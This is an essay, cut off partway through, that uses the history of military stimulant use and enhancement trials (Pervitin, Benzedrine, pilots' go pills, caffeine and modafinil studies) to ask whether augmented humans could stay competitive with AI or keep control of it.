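# Can human augmentation keep people competitive with AI? The evidence from military enhancement

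## The question and how the military record can test it

Human augmentation is the use of drugs, wearable machines or devices linked to the brain to improve a person's performance. Some technologists and defense officials see it as a way for people to keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces have tried to enhance soldiers in these ways for more than eighty years, so their record is the closest thing to a test of the idea.

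The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021) gives one of the fullest official versions of the claim. It is a joint study by British and German defense planners, with a disclaimer that it is not government policy. The study says machines are rapidly outpacing human processing power, speed of action and endurance. It says commanders receive more data than they can process, the domains of war have multiplied and become entangled, and some missiles will cover a mile every second, too fast for people to make crucial decisions unaided. It proposes enhancing people as well as improving machines, and calls augmentation "the binding agent between people and machines".

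### Keeping up and keeping control

The claim conflates two questions that can have different answers: whether augmented people could stay competitive with AI, and whether they could keep meaningful control of it.

A person is competitive if they can do a task about as well, as fast and as cheaply as the best AI system available at the time. Suppose a drug lets an analyst who searches aerial photographs for vehicles check 60 images an hour instead of 50, with no more mistakes. The analyst has improved, but is still not competitive with a program that checks 50,000 an hour just as accurately and for less money. The standard also rises as AI improves. In 2021 the British and German planners described people as "unrivalled (for now)" in general intelligence, a description that already looks dated.

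A person has meaningful control over a system when they understand what it is doing, have time to decide, and can change or stop the outcome. The planners' own example of human judgment fits this definition. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overrode an automated warning system that had wrongly identified an American missile attack. He needed some idea of how the system might be wrong, a few minutes to think, and the ability to act on his doubt. He did not need to process the warning data faster than the computer, and could not have done so.

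A person who performs worse than an AI can still keep the power to overrule it. Equal performance doesn't guarantee control, however. An operator who matches a machine at any single decision may still lose control of a thousand such machines acting at once, because there is too little time to decide. A pill that keeps a night-shift supervisor awake might improve control considerably, even though it would not raise anyone's performance above its normal daytime level.

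### Restoration and enhancement

That pill is an example of restoration, which brings a tired, stressed or sleepless person back toward their normal performance. Enhancement beyond baseline raises a rested, healthy person above their normal performance. Reports of success often don't clearly distinguish the two.

*Human Performance* (Williams, 2008), a study for the Pentagon by the JASON group of scientific advisers, described a caffeine trial among US Navy SEALs after 72 hours of intense training with almost no sleep. Well-rested troops missed about 3% of their targets; after the 72 hours they missed about 35%. The researchers then gave out caffeine and measured improvement from that low point. Measured this way, a drug that cut misses from 35% to 20% would seem very effective, even though the shooter would still perform far worse than when well rested. Since software does not get sleepy,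 people competing with AI would need to improve on the 3% rate, which a drug that only offsets fatigue cannot help them do.

Official definitions disagree about whether restoring a tired person's performance counts as augmentation. *Human Performance Optimization and Enhancement* (2021), produced by MCDC, a multinational defense research campaign, defines optimization as bringing someone up to their "biological potential", the best that individual could reach, and enhancement as taking them past it. It counts both as augmentation and treats restoration as a separate category. *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence* (Casey, Pattyn and colleagues, 2025) includes restoration in optimization, and therefore in augmentation. Caffeine for an exhausted sentry counts as augmentation only under the newer definition, so someone using that definition could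 truthfully report that augmentation works from evidence on tired people alone.

Biological potential is also hard to use because nobody can directly observe the best a given person could ever do. The baseline is more useful because researchers can measure a rested person's normal score. However, MCDC recommends treating the baseline as a range, since performance changes over a day as well as over a lifetime.

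### The exoskeleton problem

The three main kinds of augmentation are drugs, worn machines and brain devices. Drugs change the body's chemistry. Worn machines are mostly exoskeletons, which are frames or suits that add force to the joints or carry load. Brain devices include brain–computer interfaces, which link a person to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Most people would not count ordinary equipment such as rifles, radios and trucks as augmentation. Anything in between is harder to classify, and official bodies have not agreed on whether a soldier in an exoskeleton counts as augmented.

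The French armed forces' Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) counts something as augmentation if it crosses the "body barrier". This includes vaccines and slow-release caffeine but excludes an exoskeleton that needs no surgery or implant. Pfaff (2020), in *Soldier Enhancement Ethics and the Lessons of World War I*, published by the US National Defense University, similarly argues that a suit a soldier steps into is no more morally worrying than a tank, but that a suit that works through a brain chip would be different. The UK Ministry of Defence study does count exoskeletons, and concedes that its definition technically includes binoculars and night-vision goggles. US Army laboratories call such suits "physical augmentation". The disagreement continues, and the NATO Biotech Conference's *Human Enhancement Applications in Defence and Security* (2025) still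 planned a session in which participants would "collaboratively try to define the concept".

Each definition suits its author's purpose, since an ethics committee worries about what enters a soldier's body and a planner cares about what the soldier can do. For the comparison with AI, exoskeletons should count as augmentation because they are a serious attempt to make a person physically more capable. But the definition can't include all equipment, because the useful question is whether the person gets better. *The future of human enhancement in the military domain* (Klerx, 2025) includes AI itself under cognitive enhancement, even when the computer sits outside the body. By that definition, anyone with a chatbot is augmented, and the claim that augmented people can keep up with AI becomes true by definition.

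### How large is a gain?

Experiments on augmentation measure different outcomes, such as reaction times, errors and miles marched, so comparing them requires a common unit. Researchers usually use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. It lets them combine studies that used different scales, according to the glossary entry *standardised mean difference (SMD)*.

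Suppose an untreated group averages 100 points on an attention test, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. A treated group averages 105. The SMD is

(105 − 100) / 10 = 0.5

If scores follow a bell curve, 69% of the untreated people score below 105, so the average treated person outperforms about 69% of them. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Coe (2002) gives the same conversion for an SMD of 0.8, at which the average treated person outperforms 79% of the comparison group.

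An SMD measures a gain against the differences between people, which may be small compared with the gap between people and a machine. If an AI system scored 200 on the same test, it would be ten standard deviations above the untreated average, and an SMD of 0.5 would close one twentieth of that gap. The SMD also depends on who is tested. Among elite pilots whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same 5-point improvement would produce an SMD of 1.

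A statistically significant result can still be tiny, because significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce it. Williams illustrated this with a scatter plot of 100 data points in which the correlation was significant but explained just 4% of the variation.

Whether a modest gain matters depends on the contest, and here intuitions from sport mislead. Olympic athletes all come from the far edge of the human range, where a slight improvement overtakes many rivals. In Williams's simple model, an extra 0.6 standard deviations is worth as much to a national team as choosing its members from a population ten times larger. For combat Williams turned to equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which each side loses troops in proportion to the other side's numbers and effectiveness:

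dA/dt = −k_B × B  
dB/dt = −k_A × A

A and B are the numbers of troops, and k_A and k_B are the effectiveness of each soldier. It follows that k_A × A² − k_B × B² stays constant throughout the battle. Only the number of troops is squared, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective to break even. If two forces are equal in size but one has soldiers four times as effective, that side wins with losses of 13.4%. If its advantage is 5% smaller, at 3.8 times, it still wins, with losses of about 14.2%. This is a crude model of attrition and hardly a theory of competing with software, but it does show that a small individual advantage doesn't necessarily decide the outcome, though it does when the two sides are nearly equal.

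### Why armed forces are a strong test

Armed forces have had good reason, and the money, to find out whether drugs or worn machines can give healthy people large and lasting gains. NATO lists biotechnology and human enhancement among its nine priority technology areas. Its 2024 strategy aims to let individuals "operate beyond normal human limits or abilities", according to the Washington Examiner's *NATO plans to ‘leverage human enhancement technologies’*. US Army laboratories have evaluated more than 20 physical augmentation systems, from prototypes to commercial products.

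Militaries also have a more urgent need for enhancement than most civilian employers do. In a version of the Lanchester model that allows for sleep, Williams estimated that cutting the sleep soldiers require from eight hours to six would reduce casualties by 23%.

They also accept risks that civilian medicine would not. Pfaff explains that civilians take enhancements to live better, so it makes little sense for them to suffer much in the process. A soldier may take one to avoid being killed, and so may accept almost any side effect short of death or serious disability. Pfaff regards that choice as a form of coercion. Soldiers can also have less legal power to refuse. French law allows the state to restrict their rights, and the Defence Ethics Committee generally requires consent to augmentation but allows exceptions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US drug regulator let the Pentagon give troops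 a drug against nerve gas without their consent, and a court upheld the decision.

Augmentation is more likely to succeed in an institution with these advantages, so its failure there should lower expectations more than its failure in an office would.

### Where the test is weak

In the Gulf War case, the regulator granted its waiver partly because the Pentagon agreed to record each use and report adverse effects. Pfaff found that the Pentagon never fully did so, which shows that an army can give a substance to many people and learn little from it.

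Some of what they do learn stays secret. When MCDC researchers sent participating nations a questionnaire about their programs, so few replied that the researchers sent it again, and the published results cover six nations. The researchers suspected several causes, including unfamiliar terms, lost emails and classification. Secret results can include successes as well as failures. Equipment that ordinary units have used for decades is harder to keep secret, so evidence about what armies issued is more reliable than evidence about what they tested.

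Published experiments are often small and often measure the wrong thing. The caffeine trial divided 68 people into four dose groups, about 17 each if the groups were equal. Several scores on computer tests and questionnaires improved substantially, but marksmanship improved only slightly. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), an article on a British defense site, similarly describes the link from laboratory measures to military usefulness as "not yet convincing" for exoskeletons.

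Military goals also differ from the goals of a contest with AI. Armies have mostly wanted people who stay awake, carry more and endure longer. An army could achieve all of that without showing whether a person can reason, write or design as well as a machine. Tolerance of risk has changed over time, and it was not highest when the science was best. Casey and colleagues describe how twentieth-century drug-experiment scandals left military decision-makers reluctant to do any pharmacological research. The Defence Ethics Committee would now forbid all genetic enhancement, as well as any augmentation whose side effects nobody has studied first.

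The largest gap in the military record concerns the newest methods. The UK Ministry of Defence study rated genetic modification and brain interfaces as the most transformative technologies and among the least mature. The record can therefore support fairly firm conclusions about pills, weaker ones about exoskeletons, and very few about implants. Disappointing results from pills do not prove that implants will disappoint, but a method's novelty is no evidence that it works.

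Three questions apply to each body of evidence. How large was the gain, measured from a rested baseline wherever the data allow? Did it last, or did side effects and the body's adjustment cancel it? Could other people repeat it and build on it? The third may matter most against AI, because developers build each generation of systems on the one before, and a fixed gain in human performance would only postpone the point at which people fall behind.

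## Stimulants in wartime: service records and pilot surveys

Amphetamines have one of the longest records of any modern military enhancement. They are synthetic stimulants that keep people awake and dull the feeling of fatigue. Troops first took stimulants in combat in the Spanish Civil War, according to the review *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*. In the Second World War, German forces used methamphetamine (Pervitin), while the British and Americans used the somewhat weaker amphetamine (Benzedrine).

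The evidence comes from official files, doctors' reports, veterans' memories and questionnaires. Little of it compares people who took a drug with similar people who did not, so it is a much better guide to what armed forces did and why than to how much the drugs helped.

### Pervitin

The Berlin company Temmler began selling Pervitin in the winter of 1937, and at first Germans could buy it without a prescription (Andreas, 2020, *How Methamphetamine Became Part of Nazi Military Strategy*). Otto Ranke, the army's leading physiologist, read about the drug in 1938 and tested it on medical officers, 90 at first and later 150. *The Doctor Who Made Addicts of the Nazis*, Literary Hub's extract from Norman Ohler's popular history *Blitzed*, describes the tests. Volunteers took Pervitin, caffeine, Benzedrine or a placebo without knowing which, then solved mathematics and logic problems through the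 night and until four the next afternoon. By dawn the placebo group had their heads on their desks, while the Pervitin group was still working and, after more than ten hours, felt ready for a party.

They calculated faster but made more mistakes. Their concentration improved only slightly on simpler questions and not at all on complex ones. So even before the war, Ranke, the German army's own expert, had evidence that Pervitin kept people working but did not improve their work. He still thought the drug valuable because he wanted a way to rouse tired soldiers. It was also cheap. His average daily dose of four tablets cost 16 pfennigs, compared with about 50 for a night's coffee.

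Ranke asked for larger trials on regular units, but his superiors were not interested. Meanwhile, the young medical officers began taking Pervitin before examinations, and a colleague of Ranke's noted that those who admitted it had done extraordinarily badly. This is weak evidence about the drug, because badly prepared students may have been the most likely to take it. In 1939 Ranke canceled a further experiment and urged the other institute directors at his academy to forbid Pervitin there. Less than a week before the invasion of Poland, he warned the High Command that it was a "double-edged sword", though by Andreas's account he was taking it every day himself.

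The German army did not yet officially supply Pervitin when it invaded Poland in 1939, so medical officers bought their own stocks. Between April and July 1940, the manufacturer, Temmler, delivered 35 million tablets to the army and air force, according to a review of the scholarship in Psychiatric Times. Germany defeated France in six weeks during that period.

### Pervitin and the fall of France

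Andreas quotes the medical historian Peter Steinkamp, who suggested that Blitzkrieg, the German method of fast mechanized attack, "was founded on methamphetamine". Andreas also quotes another historian's remark that the whole German army was "hopped up".

The number of tablets does not support the second claim. In CRASSH's *Hitler and the Nazis were high on drugs* (2017), a criticism of Ohler's book, the historian Richard Evans calculates that 35 million tablets comes to just over ten per soldier for the six weeks, since well over three million German troops took part in the campaign. At Ranke's average dose, ten tablets would last less than three days. In practice most soldiers got none, because the tablets went mainly to tank crews.

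The same total could have kept about 200,000 men on four tablets a day for the whole six weeks. That estimate is generous, because some of the deliveries fell outside the campaign and soldiers may not have swallowed everything they received. A minority may therefore have used the drug heavily, but the whole army cannot have been on it. The High Command never ordered mass administration, and it knew that the drug affected men differently.

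Pervitin probably did help some tank crews stay awake at a decisive point in the campaign, and this narrower claim is much better supported. Heinz Guderian, the general who led the armored advance, demanded that his men go without sleep for at least three nights if necessary. Evans accepts that tank crews relied on amphetamines to drive through the Ardennes forest in three days and nights.

Nobody can say how much difference the drug made, because no comparable column made the drive without it. Andreas's account also contains other explanations for the German success. The Allies had assumed that tanks could not cross the Ardennes, and French reinforcements had not arrived when the Germans crossed the border. The same wakeful crews might have achieved far less against a defender in the right place.

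### Restriction without withdrawal

German health officials had worried about Pervitin since late 1939, when they began moving to make it prescription-only. Reports from the field added to their concern. Frequent users found that the drug gradually lost its effect, according to a *Der Spiegel* article reposted as *nazis on speed* (2007). Some had circulatory problems, and a few died. On July 1, 1941, the government classified Pervitin as a restricted substance under the Opium Law, but the troops received ten million tablets that year.

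Those ten million tablets over a year amount to less than one million a month, compared with average deliveries of almost nine million a month in the spring and summer of 1940. This fits Andreas's statement that consumption fell sharply in 1941 and 1942, although popular accounts sometimes present the ten million as proof that the restriction failed. The army used much less Pervitin but did not give it up, and officers on the eastern front went on handing it to exhausted men on the march.

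In November 1942, the US War Department's intelligence bulletin, *Tactical and Technical Trends*, printed *Memorandum on the Use of Benzedrine and Methedrine in War*. The memorandum noted that German reports on the drug had been enthusiastic in the second half of 1941, but by early 1942 tended to oppose any use without strict control.

### The Royal Air Force changes its mind

The British started with a ban but reached a similar position. *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate* (Pugh, 2016) traces their deliberations through the archives. In August 1939 a Royal Air Force (RAF) planner, Robert Saundby, asked the medical branch whether a "harmless stimulant" could let aircrews work for abnormally long periods without rest. The doctors named Benzedrine as probably the most powerful option, but advised caution because people reacted to it so differently. In September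 the RAF banned pilots from taking it on duty. Harold Whittingham, who later ran the RAF's medical services, wrote that drugging against fatigue was burning the candle at both ends.

News of German stimulant use in 1940 revived British interest, and RAF researchers began testing Benzedrine in the laboratory, including at simulated high altitude. In May 1941 they asked Frederick Bartlett, an expert on fatigue, to sum up the results. He concluded that Benzedrine stopped people's performance from getting worse by keeping them awake and interested in what they were doing, but did not improve it. He advised against regular use, said the drug could not replace sleep, and wanted each man to try it on the ground before using it in flight.

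British medical authorities also drew up guidance for all troops, which Tactical and Technical Trends reprinted. They advised that Benzedrine improves mental or physical efficiency only in people who are already tired, and that rested people should not take it in the hope of performing better. A single dose should not exceed 10 milligrams. Officers should allow the drug only in an emergency they expected to end within 12 hours, and people who had to make difficult decisions should not take it in a crisis unless they had tested their reactions beforehand.

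The RAF relied on Roland Winfield, a medical officer who flew with the crews, to find out how Benzedrine would work over Germany, because laboratory tests could not show this. Winfield began in 1941 with Coastal Command's long sea patrols, where he found that some airmen were already taking the drug secretly. He then joined Bomber Command. In September 1942, the RAF's research committee received his report on twenty bombing sorties.

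Winfield thought crews were most vulnerable on the way home, when the excitement of the attack had worn off and they felt the danger was nearly past. The caffeine tablets they already used often had little effect, but Benzedrine kept them alert, and it especially helped gunners in their cramped positions. Winfield went further than Bartlett, judging the drug suitable for pilots and navigators too, and safe to use on every operation of a six-month tour.

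This was weak evidence for such a confident conclusion. Winfield's trials were single-blind, which normally means that the observer knows who has taken the drug but the subjects do not. An observer who knows this and hopes the drug will work can easily judge the men who took it to be more alert. Twenty sorties were also far too few to show whether Benzedrine saved lives. If Bomber Command was losing one aircraft in twenty, only one loss would be expected in the whole trial. In Winfield's defense, he flew with the crews and could notice things they forgot or left out when questioned afterward, and few researchers would have taken that risk.

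The RAF's leaders had been skeptical until then. In the summer of 1942 its vice chief, Wilfrid Freeman, told the prime minister's office that giving crews Benzedrine would be to "whip the tired horse". Bomber crews often flew on several nights in quick succession, so they might never get the rest that was supposed to follow each dose. But Bomber Command was short of experienced men, and since April its heavy bombers had flown without a second pilot. In November 1942 the Air Council approved Benzedrine for operations, under medical supervision.

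That supervision was often nominal. One medical officer could be responsible for up to 2,000 people, and Pugh found no sign in airmen's accounts that they received the recommended trial dose on the ground. Miles Tripp, a bomb-aimer, recalled that he could simply ask for one or two pills after a briefing. Others took them only on the longest flights, and some refused them. Several who took them remembered headaches or lying awake after they got home. British forces bought an estimated 72 million amphetamine tablets during the war, but no figures survive for how many the RAF used.

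### Wakefulness or morale?

Historians disagree about why the British adopted Benzedrine. Rasmussen (2011), in *Medical science and the military*, argues that the scientific tests never provided solid grounds for approving it and came too late to be decisive. On this view, whatever officials wrote about fatigue, British and American officers chose amphetamine for morale, because they could see that it made men more confident and aggressive.

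Pugh replies that the RAF wanted the drug mainly for wakefulness and regarded its effects on mood as a hazard. Freeman feared that regular use would make pilots break down sooner. A June 1943 pamphlet for aircrew warned that Benzedrine could make a man feel "on top of things" while he was "making all sorts of mistakes". Airmen called the tablets "wakey-wakey pills", and almost none of those whose accounts Pugh collected mentioned euphoria or aggression.

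The veterans' testimony is the weakest part of this case. Many were speaking sixty or seventy years later, and Pugh acknowledges that they may have forgotten their emotions or avoided words that now suggest recreational drug use. The RAF had also told them that the pills were for staying awake, which probably influenced what they noticed. Winfield's report, however, described determined crews in dramatic terms, so the effects on mood were on record.

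The documents and dates are stronger evidence for Pugh's account. The RAF approved Benzedrine about two months after Winfield's findings arrived. By then it had resisted the drug for three years, and newspapers had been publicising the drug's effects on mood since 1936. The timing supports Pugh less well for the Royal Navy, which approved Benzedrine in September 1941, before the other British services. But *‘Not … like a rum-ration’* (Pugh, 2017) finds that the navy's aim was to keep sailors awake through long operations, and that its handbook told them not to take the drug daily.

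Pugh's account of the RAF's motives is more convincing than Rasmussen's. But Rasmussen also covers the American forces, whose motives can't be settled from British archives, and Pugh's reply doesn't refute his criticism of the science. The RAF did wait for evidence, but all it got was a single-blind trial on twenty flights. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for the question of competing with AI, since neither historian argues that Benzedrine made rested men perform better. If Rasmussen is right that the drug raised confidence without improving judgment, the record is even more discouraging, because people in that state would be poorly qualified to overrule a machine.

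### The Gulf War survey

American bomber crews began using stimulants in 1960 and fighter crews in 1962. According to GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications*, a declassified Air Force summary, the US Air Force had still not formally collected any data on the drugs three decades later. Pilots called the stimulants "go pills" and the sedatives they took to sleep afterward "no-go pills". The usual go pill was dextroamphetamine, the more active of the two forms of amphetamine in Benzedrine.

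After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force sent an anonymous questionnaire to its fighter squadrons and received 464 replies, a return rate of about 43%. Of those who replied, 57% had taken go pills during Desert Storm, the combat phase of the war. Most of these users took them occasionally, a quarter only once, and 17% routinely. Among users, 61% called the pills essential to their missions, or about 35% of everyone who replied.

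Because the return rate was low, the true rate of use could be anywhere from about 25%, if none of the pilots who ignored the questionnaire had taken the drug, to about 82%, if all of them had. The published version, *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995), also states the main result more cautiously, reporting that 58% to 61% of users considered the drug "beneficial or essential", a much easier standard to meet than "essential".

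Stimulant use varied from 3% of pilots in one unit to 96% in another, and it was highest in units that flew long combat patrols. Many pilots flew two or three sorties in a row, each lasting six to eight hours, and 23% had less than six hours of rest between duties. One would expect this pattern if pilots took the pills to offset exhaustion. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore be misleading, because the users had the harder jobs. Their schedule might have led them to make more mistakes, or they might have made fewer because commanders gave the hardest missions to their best pilots.

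The Air Force summary says that pilots reported no adverse side effects, but also lists one suspected case of nausea, two of jitteriness and one of spatial disorientation while flying on instruments. The published paper concludes that amphetamine improved cockpit performance and flight safety, although its questionnaire, sent out months after the war, measured neither.

Gulf War pilots took 5 milligrams every four hours. British guidance from 1942 had allowed 5 milligrams, repeated once or twice at intervals of four to six hours. The Gulf War drug was somewhat stronger by weight, but the method and purpose had barely changed in half a century.

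### Bomber and fighter pilots after 2001

*Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004) comes closest to showing that pilots used the pills as a substitute for sleep. It covers 75 B-2 bomber pilots on 94 combat sorties during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Missions lasted 16.9 hours from one airfield and 35.3 hours from another. Pilots took dextroamphetamine on 97% of the shorter sorties and napped on 13%, while on the longer ones they took it on 58% and napped on 94%.

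Pilots used the drug less often on missions that lasted a day and a half, when they had a chance to sleep, than on shorter ones. One might expect the opposite if the drug were a general aid to performance. The two groups flew different missions, so the comparison does not prove that pilots napped instead of taking the drug, but the study reports that limited opportunities for sleep influenced the decision to take it. Among pilots who took the drug, 97% noticed a benefit.

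*Fatigue and Use of Go/Nogo Pills in F-16 Pilots* (Schultz and Miller, 2004) covers a much smaller group in more detail. Schultz was the flight surgeon of a squadron that flew over Iraq and Afghanistan for three months in 2001–02, on sorties that often lasted more than eight hours. Nineteen pilots answered the 49-question survey. Sixteen had used dextroamphetamine, all of them on the way back to base or before landing. Winfield's bomber crews had needed stimulants at the same stage of their flights sixty years earlier.

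Fourteen pilots said that go pills helped them stay alert, but 16 of the 19 said they could fly a long mission without them. This seems at odds with the Gulf War pilots who called the pills essential. The difference may come from the question asked, since a pilot can believe that a mission is possible without the drug but that it would be foolish to try.

Seven of the 16 stimulant users had difficulty falling asleep afterward, so some of the added wakefulness cut into the next night's sleep. Most of the pilots also took zolpidem, a sleeping pill, and five found that it worked less well as the deployment went on. Scheduling also contributed to their fatigue. Every pilot switched between day and night flying at least weekly, and pilots on different schedules who shared a trailer woke each other up. Better planning might have reduced the need for pills, though the squadron had too few pilots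 and too little notice to plan well.

### What pilots could not know

Schultz and Miller acknowledge that their questionnaire had no specific scientific validation. Most of the pilots said their stress had stayed the same or fallen, but the flight surgeon who saw them daily thought they were far more tired than they would admit. This discrepancy is relevant to every survey of this kind.

Even an honest pilot could not say how much the drug had helped without having flown the same approach on the same night without it. Suppose a tired pilot would make ten small errors during an approach without a pill. If the pilot made seven with one, they would report a benefit, and they would probably give the same answer if they made nine. They might also give that answer if they made eleven but felt sharper.

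Amphetamine makes this problem worse because it can change how people judge themselves. The RAF's warning about feeling on top of things concerned this effect, and Ranke's volunteers showed it when they felt cheerful but made more mistakes. Expectation also matters. Bartlett had advised the RAF that suggestion would be strongest if crews associated the drug with doing their job efficiently. This may have been good medicine, but it makes the crews' later praise of the drug harder to interpret. Only an experiment in which some people unknowingly take a placebo can separate the drug's effect from that of expectation.

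The surveys also don't compare medicated pilots with rested ones. Rested people are less common in the armed forces than calling them a "baseline" would suggest. *Sleep in the United States Military* (Good, Brager and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which about 70% of US service members slept less than six hours a night. It also describes an experiment that moved army trainees' sleeping hours to suit their age, which, without any drug, made them less tired and improved their shooting.

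### Changes in what air forces authorize

Policy on stimulants has gone back and forth, with little new evidence to explain the changes. According to GulfLINK, the US bomber command that introduced them in 1960 had stopped using them by the Gulf War, while the fighter command still used them and had recently begun offering 200 milligrams of caffeine as an alternative. By 2003 bomber pilots were taking dextroamphetamine again, on nearly all of their shorter missions to Iraq.

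Dextroamphetamine was still the Air Force's approved stimulant for aircrew when Schultz and Miller published their survey in April 2004, despite the controversy that followed the 2002 Tarnak Farm bombing, in which a US pilot who had taken the drug killed Canadian soldiers. The service later withdrew dextroamphetamine and turned to modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, for the same purpose of keeping tired people working. An air force may drop a drug because of its side effects or reputation, or because it prefers an alternative, so the change does not show that dextroamphetamine had failed to keep pilots awake.

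What air forces authorize in 2026 is less certain. Stimulants remain in military use, but the public knows more about past than present practice, as *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* points out.

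## Controlled trials of stimulants and other performance drugs

The pilots who praised their go pills could not know how they would have flown on the same night without them. Controlled trials make that comparison, and their results for caffeine, dextroamphetamine and modafinil are fairly consistent. All three drugs help tired people stay alert and react quickly. They help rested people much less, and on hard problems they can slightly worsen performance.

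### How the drugs work

Adenosine builds up in the brain while a person is awake and makes them sleepy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* that caffeine weakens this effect by occupying the receptors on which adenosine acts. The adenosine is still there, so the person still needs sleep.

Dextroamphetamine raises levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. It stops nerve cells from reabsorbing dopamine and makes them release more. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) mainly blocks this reabsorption. Modafinil also slows the reabsorption of dopamine, but it affects several other messengers, and Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, say its action has been far harder to work out.

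Modafinil also stays in the body longer than caffeine. Caffeine has a half-life of four to six hours and modafinil one of 12 to 15 hours, according to Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*. Eight hours after a dose, roughly a third of the caffeine is left, compared with about two thirds of the modafinil.

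### How a crossover trial works

In a placebo-controlled crossover trial, every participant takes the drug on one occasion and an identical-looking placebo on another, and the researchers compare each person's two results. If the trial is double-blind, neither the participants nor the researchers who test them know whether a participant has taken the drug or the placebo.

Suppose a quick pilot misses two signals on the drug and five on the placebo, while a slow pilot misses 12 and 15. The drug prevents three misses for each pilot, but the slow pilot still misses far more signals on the drug than the quick pilot does on the placebo. If the researchers had given the drug to one pilot and the placebo to the other, they could have mistaken the difference between the pilots for an effect of the drug. Trials that compare separate groups need more people so that such differences average out.

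Researchers randomize the order of treatments because people get better at tests with practice. If everyone took the placebo first, the improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the drug. Researchers also leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, so that the first one can clear the body. A week is long enough for modafinil. Even if its half-life is 15 hours, the amount in the body halves 11 times in a week, leaving less than one part in 2,000.

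### Caffeine in sleep-deprived soldiers

Wang and colleagues searched for randomized trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived military personnel, or in people doing military tasks. From 5,190 records, they selected seven trials, published between 2002 and 2023. Most doses were between 200 and 400 mg, or roughly two to four cups of coffee. The last column of the table gives the share of the placebo group that the average treated person would outperform.

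| Type of task | SMD | 95% confidence interval | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance and reaction | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.96 | 77% |
| Complex cognition | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.93 | 71% |
| Military tasks | 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.71 | 67% |

The average soldier on caffeine would therefore be more vigilant than about 77% of soldiers on the placebo. This is a substantial effect for a cheap and legal drug. But everyone in the comparison was short of sleep, so the figure measures how much caffeine offset fatigue, not whether it made anyone more vigilant than they would be when rested.

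Caffeine improved speed more reliably than accuracy. In one of the trials, 20 Canadian riflemen shot at targets after 22 hours awake. Caffeine restored how quickly they engaged the targets but did not make their shooting more precise. In overnight exercises with Special Forces soldiers, it shortened run times. Wang and colleagues also describe two shooting experiments that they left out of their averages. In the first, caffeine gum improved neither marksmanship nor sprint times in simulated combat. In the second, 400 mg of caffeine made soldiers more anxious without improving their shooting at close quarters.

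This pattern fits how the drug works. A reaction test mostly measures attention, which sleepiness impairs first and which the drug can restore by blocking adenosine. Aiming a rifle or reasoning through a problem also depends on other skills that sleep loss may impair separately.

The evidence behind these averages is weaker than their narrow intervals suggest. Wang and colleagues rated only one of the seven trials at low risk of bias. Five raised some concerns and one was at high risk, mainly because of poorly reported randomization, missing data or uncertainty about whether the researchers had reported all their results.

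Wang and colleagues may also have counted some people twice. Their table lists 181 participants, but two of the trials each have 20 Special Forces men with the same average age and the same four dosing times, and these are probably the same 20 men. Some trials also contributed several scores to one average. Only five trials measured vigilance, but no result carried more than 17.25% of the weight, so the average must have included more than five results. Counting scores from the same people as separate evidence makes an estimate look more precise than it is, because those scores tend to rise and fall together. Caffeine almost certainly helps tired soldiers, but the size of the benefit is less certain than it appears from the table.

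### The Dutch air force trial

One of the seven trials, by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, also tested modafinil. Its 32 volunteers worked for the Royal Netherlands Air Force, and 21 of them were pilots. Each came to the laboratory three times, at least a week apart, after a normal day. Just after midnight, when they had been awake for about 17 hours, they took a capsule containing 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo. Two volunteers missed the caffeine night.

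The volunteers took two ten-minute tests before taking the capsule and six more times by 8 a.m. In the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), they pressed a button whenever a red signal appeared, at unpredictable intervals of two to ten seconds. A response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. In the other, harder test, they used a joystick to keep a drifting dot on target while watching for a hexagon among other shapes.

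On the PVT, both drugs beat the placebo from 2 a.m. until the end of the night. On the harder test, volunteers who had taken either drug reacted faster from 4 a.m. and missed fewer hexagons from 6 a.m. Steering improved least, with modafinil helping only at 6 and 8 a.m. and caffeine not at all. By 8 a.m., modafinil was ahead of caffeine on both PVT measures and on how sleepy people felt, as expected from its longer half-life. No one reported an adverse event.

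The volunteers had to guess which capsule they had taken each night, and they were right 54 times out of 94. Random guessing among three options would have given about 31 correct answers. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues conclude that the blinding held, but many of the volunteers could evidently feel a difference. Their expectations may have contributed to the results but are unlikely to explain them fully, because the benefits appeared and faded at roughly the times expected from the drugs' chemistry.

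This trial is particularly relevant to the armed forces because the sleep loss was ordinary. The Dutch volunteers were in much the same position as a pilot who flies a night mission after a normal working day, whereas earlier studies often kept people awake for 40 hours or more. The researchers point out that the tests were much simpler than flying.

### From reaction tests to flying

John Caldwell of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether stimulants also help pilots fly. In his earlier simulator studies, 12 Army helicopter pilots stayed awake for 36 hours and took 10 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo an hour before each of their first three flights. The drug improved most maneuvers, including descents, level flight and low-level navigation. It did not help with hovering turns or formation flying.

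In *The Efficacy of Dextroamphetamine for Sustaining Helicopter Pilot Performance*, Caldwell then repeated the experiment in a real Black Hawk helicopter. Ten pilots twice stayed awake for about 40 hours, once taking 10 mg of dextroamphetamine at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m. They made five half-hour flights with a safety pilot on board, while a computer recorded how far they strayed from their assigned heading, speed and altitude.

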